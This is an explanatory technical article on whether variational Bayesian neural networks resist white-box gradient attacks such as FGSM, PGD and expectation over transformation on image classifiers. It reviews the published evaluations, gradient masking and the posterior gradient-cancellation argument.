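# Variational Bayesian neural networks as a defence against white-box attacks on image classifiers

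## Fixed and random weights in image classifiers, and attacks that use the gradient

In a variational Bayesian neural network, every weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. To classify an image, the system draws several complete sets of weights from these distributions, runs the image through each network and averages the class probabilities. The method grew out of work on uncertainty and overfitting, but some researchers have since claimed that the random weights also make a classifier harder to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to an image. The baseline for comparison is an ordinary, fixed-weight network, which has one learned value for each weight.

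A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. The network combines these numbers with its weights, layer by layer, and outputs a probability for each class. The loss L(w, x, y) measures the network's error, where w stands for all the weights, x for the image and y for its correct class. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in a neural network, gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and training uses these slopes to adjust the weights and reduce the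 loss. The same calculation gives the slope with respect to each pixel. In the basic attack, the attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the pixel slopes to change the image in a way that increases the loss.

### Adversarial examples and the white-box threat model

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning system give a wrong output. For images, the definition needs a limit on how much the original can be changed, because otherwise an attacker could paste in a different picture. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the common definition, in which x′ is an adversarial example for x if the classifier gets x′ wrong and the distance between x and x′ is at most some small number ε. This assumes that such a small change doesn't alter the true class. Some papers also require that the classifier gets the original x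 right.

Most studies of Bayesian networks use the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change in any single value. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so one level is 1/255 on the scale from 0 to 1. At ε = 8/255, about 0.031, the attacker may change all 3,072 colour values at once, each by up to eight levels in either direction, so a stored value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128.

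Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. If the attacker moves each input by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the sum shifts by εmn, so the shift grows with the number of inputs even though each input changes by only ε. With 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.05 and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 4.8. Moving each input by the same amount in a random direction typically shifts the sum by only about 0.09, because most of the changes cancel. A classifier that tolerates a lot of random noise may therefore still fail under a much smaller attack.

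A threat model defines the attacker's goal, the changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong class that the attacker chose in advance. The standard assumption for testing a defence is that the attacker is white-box, meaning that they have the model and all its parameters. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), assumes that a white-box attacker also has the training data and knows what defences are in place. NIST concedes that this assumption is very strong, but justifies it as a way to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and look at the outputs.

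When weights are random, it is unclear what "all its parameters" covers. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random values that the defender draws anew for each prediction meet these conditions, as long as the attacker knows the distribution. A random vector that stays the same and is added to every output does not, because an attacker could subtract it after a few queries. An attacker with white-box access to a Bayesian neural network (BNN) therefore knows the distribution of every weight and can sample as many networks as computing power allows, but does not know which ones the defender will sample next.

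Carlini and colleagues also admit that a limit on pixel changes matches real threats poorly, since a real attacker need not stay within eight levels. They defend it as a necessary test because a classifier that fails it will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks, although one that passes may still fail them. Most studies report robust accuracy, the share of attacked test images that the classifier still gets right. Finding the worst image within the limit is usually intractable, so each study reports accuracy against the worst images that its own attacks found. The true robust accuracy on the same images can therefore be lower than the reported figure but not higher, and a weak attack makes the defence look stronger than it is.

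### FGSM, PGD and adversarial training

The simplest attack of this kind is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(w, x, y)\big)$$

Here ∇ₓL is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to the pixels, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each slope. The formula follows from treating the loss as linear near x. Under that approximation, a change δ raises the loss by the sum, over all pixels, of slope times change. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the attacker maximises this sum by changing every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, however small the slope. For logistic regression, a two-class linear model without hidden layers, this is exactly the worst change possible within that limit. In a deep network, the slopes change as the pixels change,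 so one large step can overshoot.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many short steps and recomputing the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(w, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

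The step size α is smaller than ε. If a pixel moves more than ε from its original value, the projection Π sets it to the nearest permitted value. Implementations also keep each value between 0 and 1. Suppose a colour value starts at level 120, with ε at eight levels and α at two. Four upward steps bring it to 128, and a fifth would give 130, which the projection resets to 128. If the slope has changed sign by then because the other pixels have also changed, the fifth step lowers the value to 126 instead. FGSM would have moved the value to 128 in a single step and left it there.

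Since the loss surface has many separate peaks, the result of PGD might depend heavily on where it starts. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points within the permitted range around each of five images. The runs ended at different places but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. Their evidence came from networks with fixed weights, where the gradient at a given image is the same every time it is computed, while in a network with random weights it changes with each draw of the weights.

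The same paper stated adversarial training, the main defence, as a problem with an attack inside it:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(w, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change δ that raises the loss most for the current weights. The outer minimum is training, which chooses weights that make this worst-case loss low on average over the data. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images, holds the altered images fixed, computes the gradient of their loss with respect to the weights and takes an ordinary training step. The trainer must make new adversarial images for each update because the old ones become less effective as the weights change. With ten PGD steps, each update needs ten extra forward and backward passes through the network, so training takes roughly eleven times as much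 computation as normal.

A solution with low loss at the true inner maximum would guarantee that no permitted change could raise the loss much. PGD only approximates that maximum, so training does not provide this guarantee in practice. Three years earlier, Goodfellow and colleagues had used a version of adversarial training that needed less computation, giving equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM images. NIST still lists adversarial training among the most promising defences against this kind of attack, but notes that it lowers accuracy.

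The min-max formula allows the weights w to be random instead of fixed, so a BNN can be trained with or without adversarial training. Experiments can therefore test whether random weights protect a classifier by themselves, and whether they add to the protection that adversarial training already gives a fixed-weight network.

### From one set of weights to a posterior

Ordinary training looks for the weights w that maximise the likelihood p(D | w), which is the product of the probabilities that the network assigns to the correct label of each image in the training data D. This is the same as minimising the cross-entropy summed over the data. A large network can fit its training images about equally well with many different settings of the weights, but ordinary training keeps only one.

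A Bayesian treatment keeps them all, in proportion to their plausibility. It begins with a prior, p(w), a distribution over the weights that the designer chooses before looking at the data. A common choice is a Gaussian for each weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, for which the shorthand is N(0, 1). Bayes' theorem then combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the distribution over weights given the training data:

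$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw$$

A prior alone does not make a network Bayesian in this sense. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) point out in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* that searching for the single most probable w under a Gaussian prior amounts to weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights in fixed-weight training. This procedure keeps only the peak of the posterior.

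For any one setting of the weights, the numerator is easy to compute with one pass through the training data. The denominator, p(D), called the evidence, is an integral over every possible combination of weights. Uchendu, Menart and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, give this as the reason an exact solution is infeasible. Even a crude grid, with ten trial values for each of only a thousand weights, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and each needs its own pass through the data. There is also no formula to replace the sum, because the output of a neural network is too complicated a function of its weights.

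### Variational inference

Variational inference avoids the integral by searching a simple family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior. The usual family makes every weight an independent Gaussian with its own mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, which gives a distribution q(w) over all the weights. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q ‖ p), measures how far q is from a distribution p. It is the average under q of log q(w) − log p(w), and it is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

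Computing the divergence from q to the posterior directly would need the evidence again. Writing out the posterior by Bayes' theorem and rearranging gives a way round:

$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)}_{\text{evidence lower bound}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w \mid D)\big)$$

The last term is the distance to the posterior, which training should reduce. It is never negative, so the sum of the two terms under the brace cannot exceed log p(D) and is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Because the left-hand side does not depend on q, changing q to raise the bound lowers the distance by the same amount. Apart from q, the bound contains only the likelihood and the prior. Its first term is higher for distributions whose sampled networks fit the training data better, and its second term penalises moving away from the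 prior. Researchers often flip the signs and minimise the result as a loss.

Assuming that the weights are independent restricts the approximation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) made this assumption in *Adv-BNN* for simplicity and speed, but warned that the approximation can be far from the true posterior when weights depend on one another, as weights in the same filter of an image network seem to. For example, if two weights have a joint Gaussian posterior with correlation 0.9, the closest independent pair under this measure has standard deviations only 44% as large as the true ones. The approximation can therefore have less randomness than the exact posterior, so results from testing a variational BNN may not apply to exact Bayesian inference.

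How much randomness survives training depends on the balance between the two terms of the bound, and the arithmetic for a single weight is short. Liu and colleagues give the KL divergence between any two Gaussians in closed form; for a weight with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a prior of N(0, 1), it reduces to

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log\frac{1}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + \mu^2}{2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

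For a weight with mean 0.3, the penalty at σ = 0.1 is 2.303 + 0.05 − 0.5, or about 1.85 nats. At σ = 0.5 it is 0.693 + 0.17 − 0.5, or about 0.36 nats. The mean contributes 0.045 in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from σ. Narrowing σ from 0.5 to 0.1 adds 1.49 nats to the penalty, which is worthwhile only if it raises the expected log-likelihood of the whole training set by more than that. It easily does when the data determine the weight precisely. When the fit hardly depends on the weight, the gain is close to zero and the wider distribution gives a better objective.

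If the training loss, summed over the data, is roughly a parabola in the weight with curvature h, the bound is highest at σ² = 1/(1 + h). A larger h means that the weight's exact value matters more. A weight with h = 99 has a standard deviation of 0.1, a weight with h = 3 has 0.5, and a weight that has no effect on the loss has the prior's value of 1. Training therefore leaves the noise mostly in weights that the data do not determine. Noise in these weights also changes the network's output least on the training images, though the calculation does not show that this holds for images that an attacker has altered.

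Practitioners often weaken the penalty. Liu and colleagues multiply it by a factor between 0 and 1, because the full term can be too strong for a small dataset or a large model. With a factor of 0.1, the weight with h = 3 would have a standard deviation of about 0.18 instead of 0.5. Two networks that are both called variational BNNs may therefore contain very different amounts of noise.

### Training by sampling, and prediction by averaging

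The expected log-likelihood in the bound is an average over infinitely many networks, which nobody can compute exactly. Blundell and colleagues estimate it by sampling, in an algorithm that they named Bayes by Backprop. The difficulty is that training must adjust μ and σ, while the sampled weight comes out of a random draw, and one cannot differentiate through a draw as such. Their solution separates the two:

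$$w = \mu + \sigma \times \text{noise}, \qquad \text{noise} \sim N(0, 1)$$

The noise now comes from a distribution with no learned parameters, and for any given draw, w is a differentiable function of μ and σ. Each training step draws new noise for every weight, computes the weights, runs the images through the network and uses standard backpropagation to find the gradient of the loss with respect to w. The gradient with respect to μ is the same, and the gradient with respect to σ is the gradient for w multiplied by the noise.

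For example, if μ = 0.3, σ = 0.1 and the draw is −1.2, the weight is 0.18. If the summed training loss has slope 2 there, the data contribute 2 to the slope for μ and −2.4 to the slope for σ. The KL penalty adds μ = 0.3 to the slope for μ and σ − 1/σ = −9.9 to the slope for σ. The totals are 2.3 and −12.3, so a step downhill lowers the mean and widens the distribution. The estimate from a single draw is noisy but correct on average, and training takes many thousands of steps. To keep σ positive, Blundell and colleagues store another number ρ and set σ = log(1 + exp(ρ)), while Liu and colleagues use an exponential. When training uses small batches of images, the penalty has to be divided among the batches, because otherwise it would be counted in full for every batch.

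Blundell and colleagues also estimated the penalty from the sampled weights. In their experiments this worked as well as the closed formula, and it allowed priors for which no such formula exists. They preferred a mixture of two Gaussians centred on zero, one wide and one very narrow, which keeps many weights close to zero while letting others grow.

After training, the network has no single answer to give. The Bayesian prediction for a new image is the average of the class probabilities over the whole posterior, and a variational BNN approximates it with S networks drawn from q:

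$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p\big(y \mid x, w^{(s)}\big)$$

The mean prediction is the average of the class probabilities from several sampled networks. If three networks assign "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the mean prediction for "cat" is 0.6, although the third network on its own would probably have chosen another class. The mean prediction generally differs from the output of one network with every weight at its mean μ, because class probabilities are not a linear function of the weights. An evaluation that sets all the noise to zero tests a fixed-weight network, even if the training was Bayesian.

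A variational Bayesian network needs more storage and computing time than a fixed-weight network. Each weight has a mean and a standard deviation, so a network with ten million weights has twenty million numbers to learn and store. This is a small increase compared with an ordinary ensemble of separately trained networks, as Blundell and colleagues stress, because the same twenty million numbers can produce any number of different networks. The increase is larger at prediction, where averaging 30 sampled networks takes 30 forward passes per image instead of one.

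Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) places among the Metropolis–Hastings algorithms, builds a long chain of weight settings by following gradients of the likelihood times the prior. It does not need the evidence, p(D), because it uses only ratios of posterior probability, in which p(D) cancels. Its samples approach the exact posterior as the chain grows, so it has become the reference standard for small BNNs. But the experiments in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) needed hundreds of TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning, and Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, put HMC's practical limit at a few hundred thousand parameters.

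Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time, so that repeated passes over one image give different outputs to average. Feng and colleagues class both Monte Carlo dropout and Bayes by Backprop as particularly simple forms of variational inference. Monte Carlo dropout uses the random pattern of missing units in place of Gaussian noise on the weights.

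## Why random weights might resist an attack, and how the attacker adapts

Researchers have proposed four reasons why random weights might make a classifier harder to attack. First, the attacker computes a gradient on one sampled network, but the defender classifies the image with others, on which the same change may have little effect. Second, the gradients of the sampled networks may cancel when the attacker averages them, as a theorem predicts under idealised conditions. Third, the prior makes small weights more probable, and the output of a network with small weights changes slowly as the pixels change. Fourth, the sampled networks may disagree about an attacked image, so the system could detect the disagreement and withhold its prediction. Attackers can target this signal too. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) describes attacks that distort the uncertainty of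 variational BNNs with small changes to the input and need only samples of the model's predictions.

### A gradient from the wrong network

Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, explain the mismatch between the attacker's network and the defender's geometrically. The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes, which is right as long as its margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of the other, is positive. If the weights are fixed, the smallest change to the image that causes an error is in the direction opposite the gradient of the margin, and its length is the margin divided by the length of the gradient. With a margin of 1 and a gradient of length 2, a change of length 0.5 is enough. Length here is Euclidean (ℓ2) distance over all pixels.

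If the defender draws new weights after the attacker has chosen a direction, that direction makes some angle α with the steepest path for the new network. The distance to an error is then

$$\text{distance} = \frac{\text{margin}}{\text{gradient length} \times \cos\alpha}$$

If a change of length 0.5 along a network's steepest path is just enough to cause an error, a change that points 60° away from that path has to be twice as long, 1.0, because the cosine of 60° is 0.5. At 90° or more, no change in that direction causes an error. An attack of length 0.7 would therefore cause an error in the network that the attacker used, but not in a second network with the same margin and gradient length whose steepest path lies 60° away.

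The formula is exact only for linear classifiers. Däubener and Fischer tested it on a BNN with 100 images from Fashion-MNIST, a benchmark of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and it predicted the accuracy under attack well for small changes to the images. A version that they proved for smooth non-linear networks was too conservative to predict much. Large margins and small gradients also protect fixed-weight networks, so the angle is the only part of the formula specific to random weights. This angle grows when the gradients of the sampled networks vary a lot compared with their mean. With thousands of pixels, two purely random directions are almost always close to 90° apart, so an attacker who relies on one very noisy gradient may achieve little.

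### The prior and the smoothness of the network

Blaas and Roberts (2021), in *The Effect of Prior Lipschitz Continuity on the Adversarial Robustness*, asked whether a designer could make a variational BNN more robust by choosing a prior that keeps the network's Lipschitz constant small. This constant is the largest ratio between a change in the network's output and the change in its input. If it is 2, an input change of size 0.1 cannot move the output by more than 0.2.

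They show that, for a network with the usual activation functions, the constant of the mean prediction is at most the product of the average norms of the layers' weight matrices, where the norm measures the overall size of the weights. Under a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance α², the average norm of a layer with C weights is at most α√C. A layer that connects 32 units to 64 has 2,048 weights, so its limit is about 45 at a variance of 1 and about 14 at a variance of 0.1. Their network had four such layers, so a tenfold cut in the variance lowers the product a hundredfold. Their estimates from pairs of images roughly agreed with this. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, the estimated constant before training fell from 126 to 0.9 when they reduced the prior variance from 1 to 0.1.

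After training it fell only from 7.6 to 3.7. The single-weight calculation in the previous section suggests why. With a prior variance of α² instead of 1, the best variance for a weight becomes 1/(h + 1/α²), where h is the curvature of the training loss. For a weight that matters little, with h = 3, reducing the prior variance from 1 to 0.1 reduces the weight's variance from 0.25 to 0.08. For a weight with h = 99, the variance changes only from 0.0100 to 0.0092. The prior therefore has little influence on the weights that the data determine, and these weights contribute most to distinguishing the classes.

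Blaas and Roberts trained small networks on 5,000 images and attacked 1,000 test images with several versions of PGD at ε = 0.1, keeping the strongest result. The figures are averages over five training runs. The second column gives the estimated Lipschitz constant after training on MNIST.

| Prior variance | Lipschitz constant, MNIST | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, attacked |
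|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 94.5% | 23.6% | 83.4% | 6.2% |
| 1 | 7.6 | 94.8% | 30.9% | 82.7% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 32.6 | 93.3% | 20.5% | 80.5% | 8.8% |

With a prior variance of 0.01, the network gives each of the ten classes a probability of about 0.1 whatever the image, so no attack can change its answer, but it is no more accurate than guessing. Among the priors that leave a usable classifier, a smoother network was not reliably more robust. On MNIST, reducing the variance from 10 to 1 raised robust accuracy by ten points, but reducing it further to 0.1 lowered robust accuracy by seven. On Fashion-MNIST, every usable network did worse than guessing under attack, and the smallest usable variance gave the lowest robust accuracy.

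The loss on attacked MNIST images fell steadily as the prior tightened, from 18.5 to 6.6 to 3.6. The networks with tighter priors were apparently less confident in their errors but did not always make fewer of them. Blaas and Roberts suggest that the prior may also shrink the margin, which would cancel the benefit of a smaller slope. However, they think the steady fall in the loss is evidence against this explanation.

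The experiment had no fixed-weight network for comparison, and the theory does not imply that randomness makes the function smooth. For given mean weights, adding noise increases the average norm, which loosens the bound. Any benefit from the prior would therefore come from small weights, which a fixed-weight network can also get through weight decay.

### Expectation over transformation and gradient masking

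An attacker who knows the weight distribution can look for a change to the image that works on average over that distribution, instead of one that works on a single network. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced this method, expectation over transformation (EOT), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. They wanted to make physical objects that a classifier would get wrong from any viewpoint, without knowing the angle, lighting or camera noise in advance. EOT maximises the average log-probability of the wrong class over a distribution of such conditions, and estimates the gradient from new random samples at every step. They used it to 3D-print a turtle that a standard classifier labelled as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and as a turtle in two.

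For a BNN, a draw of the weights takes the place of a viewpoint. The attacker looks for the permitted change that maximises the average loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[L(w, x+\delta, y)\big]$$

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used EOT in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* to show that random defences can look much stronger than they are. They studied gradient masking, in which a classifier appears robust because its gradients are useless to the attacker, even though adversarial images exist within the limit. Randomness can cause this because a gradient from a single draw can be a poor estimate of the average. They found that seven of nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference relied on some form of masking, and they defeated six of these completely and one partly.

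Two of the defeated defences were random. One, stochastic activation pruning, switches off some of a network's units at random during prediction. Its inventors had tested it only against attacks that take a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues repaired a numerical fault, then attacked in many steps, summing ten gradients from separate random draws at each step. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at ε = 0.031. The other defence resizes and pads each image at random before classification. Its inventors had attacked it using a small fixed set of random patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and had called an attack on a larger set computationally impossible. EOT reduced accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs.

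Neither defence learns a distribution over its weights, so these results do not measure how robust a variational BNN is. But they do show that resistance to single-draw attacks can disappear entirely once the attacker averages. Athalye and colleagues also list signs of masking that apply to any classifier:

- a one-step attack does better than an iterative one;
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box one;
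- random search finds adversarial images where gradients do not;
- a larger ε does not lead to more errors;
- the classifier still gets some images right when the attacker may change them without limit.

### How many samples each side needs

The defender's averaging helps the attacker. In one BNN that Däubener and Fischer trained on Fashion-MNIST, the output for the correct class had an average standard deviation of about 0.019 across sampled networks. The average of 100 networks would then have a standard deviation of only about 0.002. An attacker who averages another 100 sampled networks gets almost the same function as the defender, and can attack it much like a fixed-weight network.

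Averaging gradients over more sampled networks gives the attacker a better direction. Suppose the mean gradient of the margin has length 1 and each sampled network adds noise of length 3 in a random direction. If the attacker moves against the average of S gradients, the defender's margin falls, on average, at 1/√(1 + 9/S) of the greatest possible rate. This is 32% with one sample, 73% with ten and 96% with a hundred.

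The defender's number of samples does not appear in this formula. Däubener and Fischer derive the same result more generally. When the defender averages more networks, the angle to the attacker's direction shrinks, but so does the length of the defender's gradient, and the two effects cancel. Their experiments matched this result. Under a one-step attack that used 100 samples, the Fashion-MNIST network had 35.8% accuracy when the defender used one sample and 36.5% when the defender used 100. The same increase raised accuracy on clean images from 83.0% to 85.2%. By contrast, giving the attacker more samples lowered the accuracy of every model they tested.

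They conclude that extra samples can weaken the protection but never remove it, because the defender's draw keeps the angle above zero even if the attacker has infinitely many samples. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) makes a similar argument about defences built on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. It describes EOT as a transfer attack, meaning one the attacker computes on one model and uses on another, and reports that averaged gradients worked only slightly better than those from a different random draw.

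The remaining angle may protect less than this suggests. In the linear case, noise from the defender's draw is as likely to help the attacker as to hinder them. Once the attacker knows the mean gradient, the attack therefore reduces the margin, on average, by as much as it would in a fixed-weight network with that gradient. The noise then affects only which individual predictions survive, and its effect is largest when the defender uses few samples. Randomness is therefore more likely to give lasting protection to a system that makes each prediction with a single, very noisy draw than to a BNN that averages 100 networks.

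### Three versions of PGD

The simplest way to run PGD on a BNN is to draw one set of weights at each step and follow the gradient of that network. Liu and colleagues used this single-sample PGD to test *Adv-BNN*. In *Comment on Adv-BNN*, Zimmermann (2019) objected that the gradient of one network can point in an unrepresentative direction, and proposed averaging the gradients of several networks. Noise is especially harmful to the usual form of PGD, which keeps only the sign of each pixel's slope. If the slope for a pixel averages 1 over the posterior, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 3, one sample gives the right sign 63% of the time and the average of ten samples gives it 85% of the time. Single-sample PGD is weaker but still of some use, because its errors partly cancel over many steps.

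Averaged-gradient PGD raises the average loss of the sampled networks. But the defender classifies with the networks' mean prediction, so Feng and colleagues argue that the attacker should raise the loss of that prediction instead. The difference between the two attacks is easy to derive when there are two classes.

Let zᵢ be the logit of sampled network i, meaning its raw score for the true class before the network turns it into a probability. The probability is pᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−zᵢ)), and its slope with respect to zᵢ is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Write gᵢ for the gradient of zᵢ with respect to the pixels. The loss of one network is −log pᵢ, and by the chain rule its gradient is

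$$-\frac{1}{p_i}\,p_i(1-p_i)\,g_i = -(1-p_i)\,g_i$$

Averaged-gradient PGD therefore follows

$$-\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}(1-p_i)\,g_i$$

Mean-prediction PGD first averages the probabilities, giving p̄, and then takes the gradient of −log p̄, which is

$$-\frac{1}{S\,\bar p}\sum_{i=1}^{S}p_i(1-p_i)\,g_i$$

The factor in front of the sum is the same for every network, so it does not affect the direction. The two attacks differ only in the weight on each network's logit gradient, which is 1 − pᵢ in the first and pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) in the second.

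Suppose three networks give the true class probabilities of 0.01, 0.9 and 0.9. The attack has already fooled the first, but the mean prediction is 0.603, so the classifier is still right. Averaged-gradient PGD weights the networks by 0.99, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives the fooled network 83% of the total. Mean-prediction PGD weights them by 0.0099, 0.09 and 0.09, which gives the fooled network 5%. Pushing the fooled network's probability to zero would lower the mean only to 0.600. To change the answer, the attacker has to bring the other two below about 0.745, and mean-prediction PGD puts nearly all the weight on those two.

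The losses differ in the same way. The average loss of the three networks is 1.61, which a single network would reach only by giving the true class a probability of 0.2, while the loss of the mean prediction is 0.51. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the probability, so the average loss is never below the loss of the mean prediction. An attack can therefore raise the average loss a lot without raising the loss of the mean prediction by much, which is why Feng and colleagues call the averaged-gradient version the weaker attack.

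The two attacks hardly differ at the start. When every network is confident and correct, each pᵢ is close to 1 and each network's weight is almost the same in both attacks. For probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.9, the weights are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 in the first attack and 0.0099, 0.0475 and 0.09 in the second. The weights differ more once the attack has fooled some networks and not others, so the difference should matter more for PGD with many steps than for FGSM, and more for a posterior whose networks disagree.

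Averaging does not prevent another kind of masking, which occurs when the sampled networks are very confident. In both formulas, a network's contribution vanishes as pᵢ approaches 1. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds pᵢ to exactly 1 once the logit exceeds about 17, which makes the factor 1 − pᵢ zero. If this happens in every sampled network, the computed gradient is zero, and drawing more equally confident samples does not help. The attacker can instead use a loss based on the gaps between logits, which still have a gradient when they are large. Feng and colleagues recommend monitoring the gradients throughout an attack, because they should never vanish.

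### Attacking the network at the posterior mean

The attacker must run another forward and backward pass for every additional weight sample. In *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid this by setting every weight to its posterior mean and attacking that fixed-weight network. They then tested the altered images on the BNN itself, averaging its predictions over 50 weight samples. The variational networks were small image classifiers for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The attacks used a logit loss because the networks were often so confident that cross-entropy gave no gradient.

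A single FGSM step on the posterior-mean network was about as effective as FGSM using five sampled networks on MNIST and seven on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST it took 88 milliseconds per batch, compared with 366 for the five-sample version. Ten-step PGD using several sampled networks at each step was generally more effective than this single step. PGD on the posterior-mean network was less effective than multi-sample PGD because the extra steps exploited details of that one network that the sampled networks did not share.

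The shortcut also makes adversarial training faster. Däubener and colleagues trained BNNs with attacked images in about 30% of the batches. Training on MNIST took 134 seconds with the posterior-mean attack and 1,067 seconds with ten-sample PGD. However, only five-sample and ten-sample PGD training consistently made the networks more robust.

The posterior-mean attack works best alongside other attacks when testing a finished defence. Blaas and Roberts included PGD on the posterior-mean network in case the averaged gradient was close to zero near the original images. They also ran averaged-gradient PGD from random starting points, with and without the sign function, and found that it was consistently stronger with the sign. When a BNN withstands an attack even at a large ε, Feng and colleagues advise attacking a network with fixed weights taken from the posterior, or several such networks,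 before concluding that the BNN is robust.

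## The argument that gradients cancel when averaged over the posterior, and its re-test

Averaging gradients over many sampled networks helps an attacker only if something is left after the averaging. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, argued that under idealised conditions nothing is. Their theorem concerns a BNN with unlimited units and unlimited training data. For almost every image x that the data distribution can produce, it gives

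$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim p(w \mid D)}\big[\nabla_x L(w, x, y)\big] = 0$$

An attacker who computed this average exactly would get zero for every pixel, so FGSM and averaged-gradient PGD would have no direction to follow. Carbone and colleagues also reported that BNNs kept more than 90% accuracy on attacked MNIST digits. Feng and colleagues do not contest the theorem, but they found errors in the attack code. Their corrected attack reduced accuracy on MNIST to almost zero.

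### The premises of the theorem

Carbone and colleagues assume that real images occupy a small part of the space of possible images. An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 pixels, so each image is a point in a space with 784 dimensions, where most points look like static. Handwritten digits vary in slant, thickness and shape, but their corner pixels are black in every training image. The theorem treats the possible digits as a smooth surface, the data manifold, with fewer dimensions than the space around it. An attacker can change an image along this surface, towards another plausible digit, or perpendicular to it, towards images unlike any in the data.

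They also assume that every network in the posterior has zero loss on the whole surface, including on images not in the training set. This assumption comes from earlier proofs that gradient descent reaches the lowest possible loss when the network and the data both grow without limit. Under this assumption, the sampled networks agree everywhere on the surface and can differ only away from it.

If the loss is constant along the surface, any gradient must be perpendicular to it. If the surface filled all 784 dimensions around an image, no perpendicular direction would remain, and even a fixed-weight network would have a zero gradient there. In this limit, a gradient attack can therefore succeed only where the data don't cover every direction. It may still fail there, because a network may also behave well in directions the data don't cover.

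The next step pairs each network with one that has the opposite gradient. If a network's loss gradient at x is a vector v perpendicular to the surface, Carbone and colleagues add to the network's output a small bump that is zero on the surface and reverses the perpendicular slope at x. The resulting function gives the same predictions for all real images but has the gradient −v at x. If the network has unlimited units, some setting of its weights can represent this function.

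Finally, they assume an uninformative prior, meaning a uniform or very wide one. The two networks fit the data equally well, so their likelihoods are the same. If the prior doesn't favour either network, both have equal weight in the posterior, and v and −v cancel.

Showing that each network has an opposite does not establish exact cancellation. All the weight settings with gradient v must together have the same posterior probability as all those with gradient −v, and many more settings might produce v than −v. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, largely the same team, state this requirement in their 2022 follow-up, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, and describe the 2020 cancellation claim as a conjecture.

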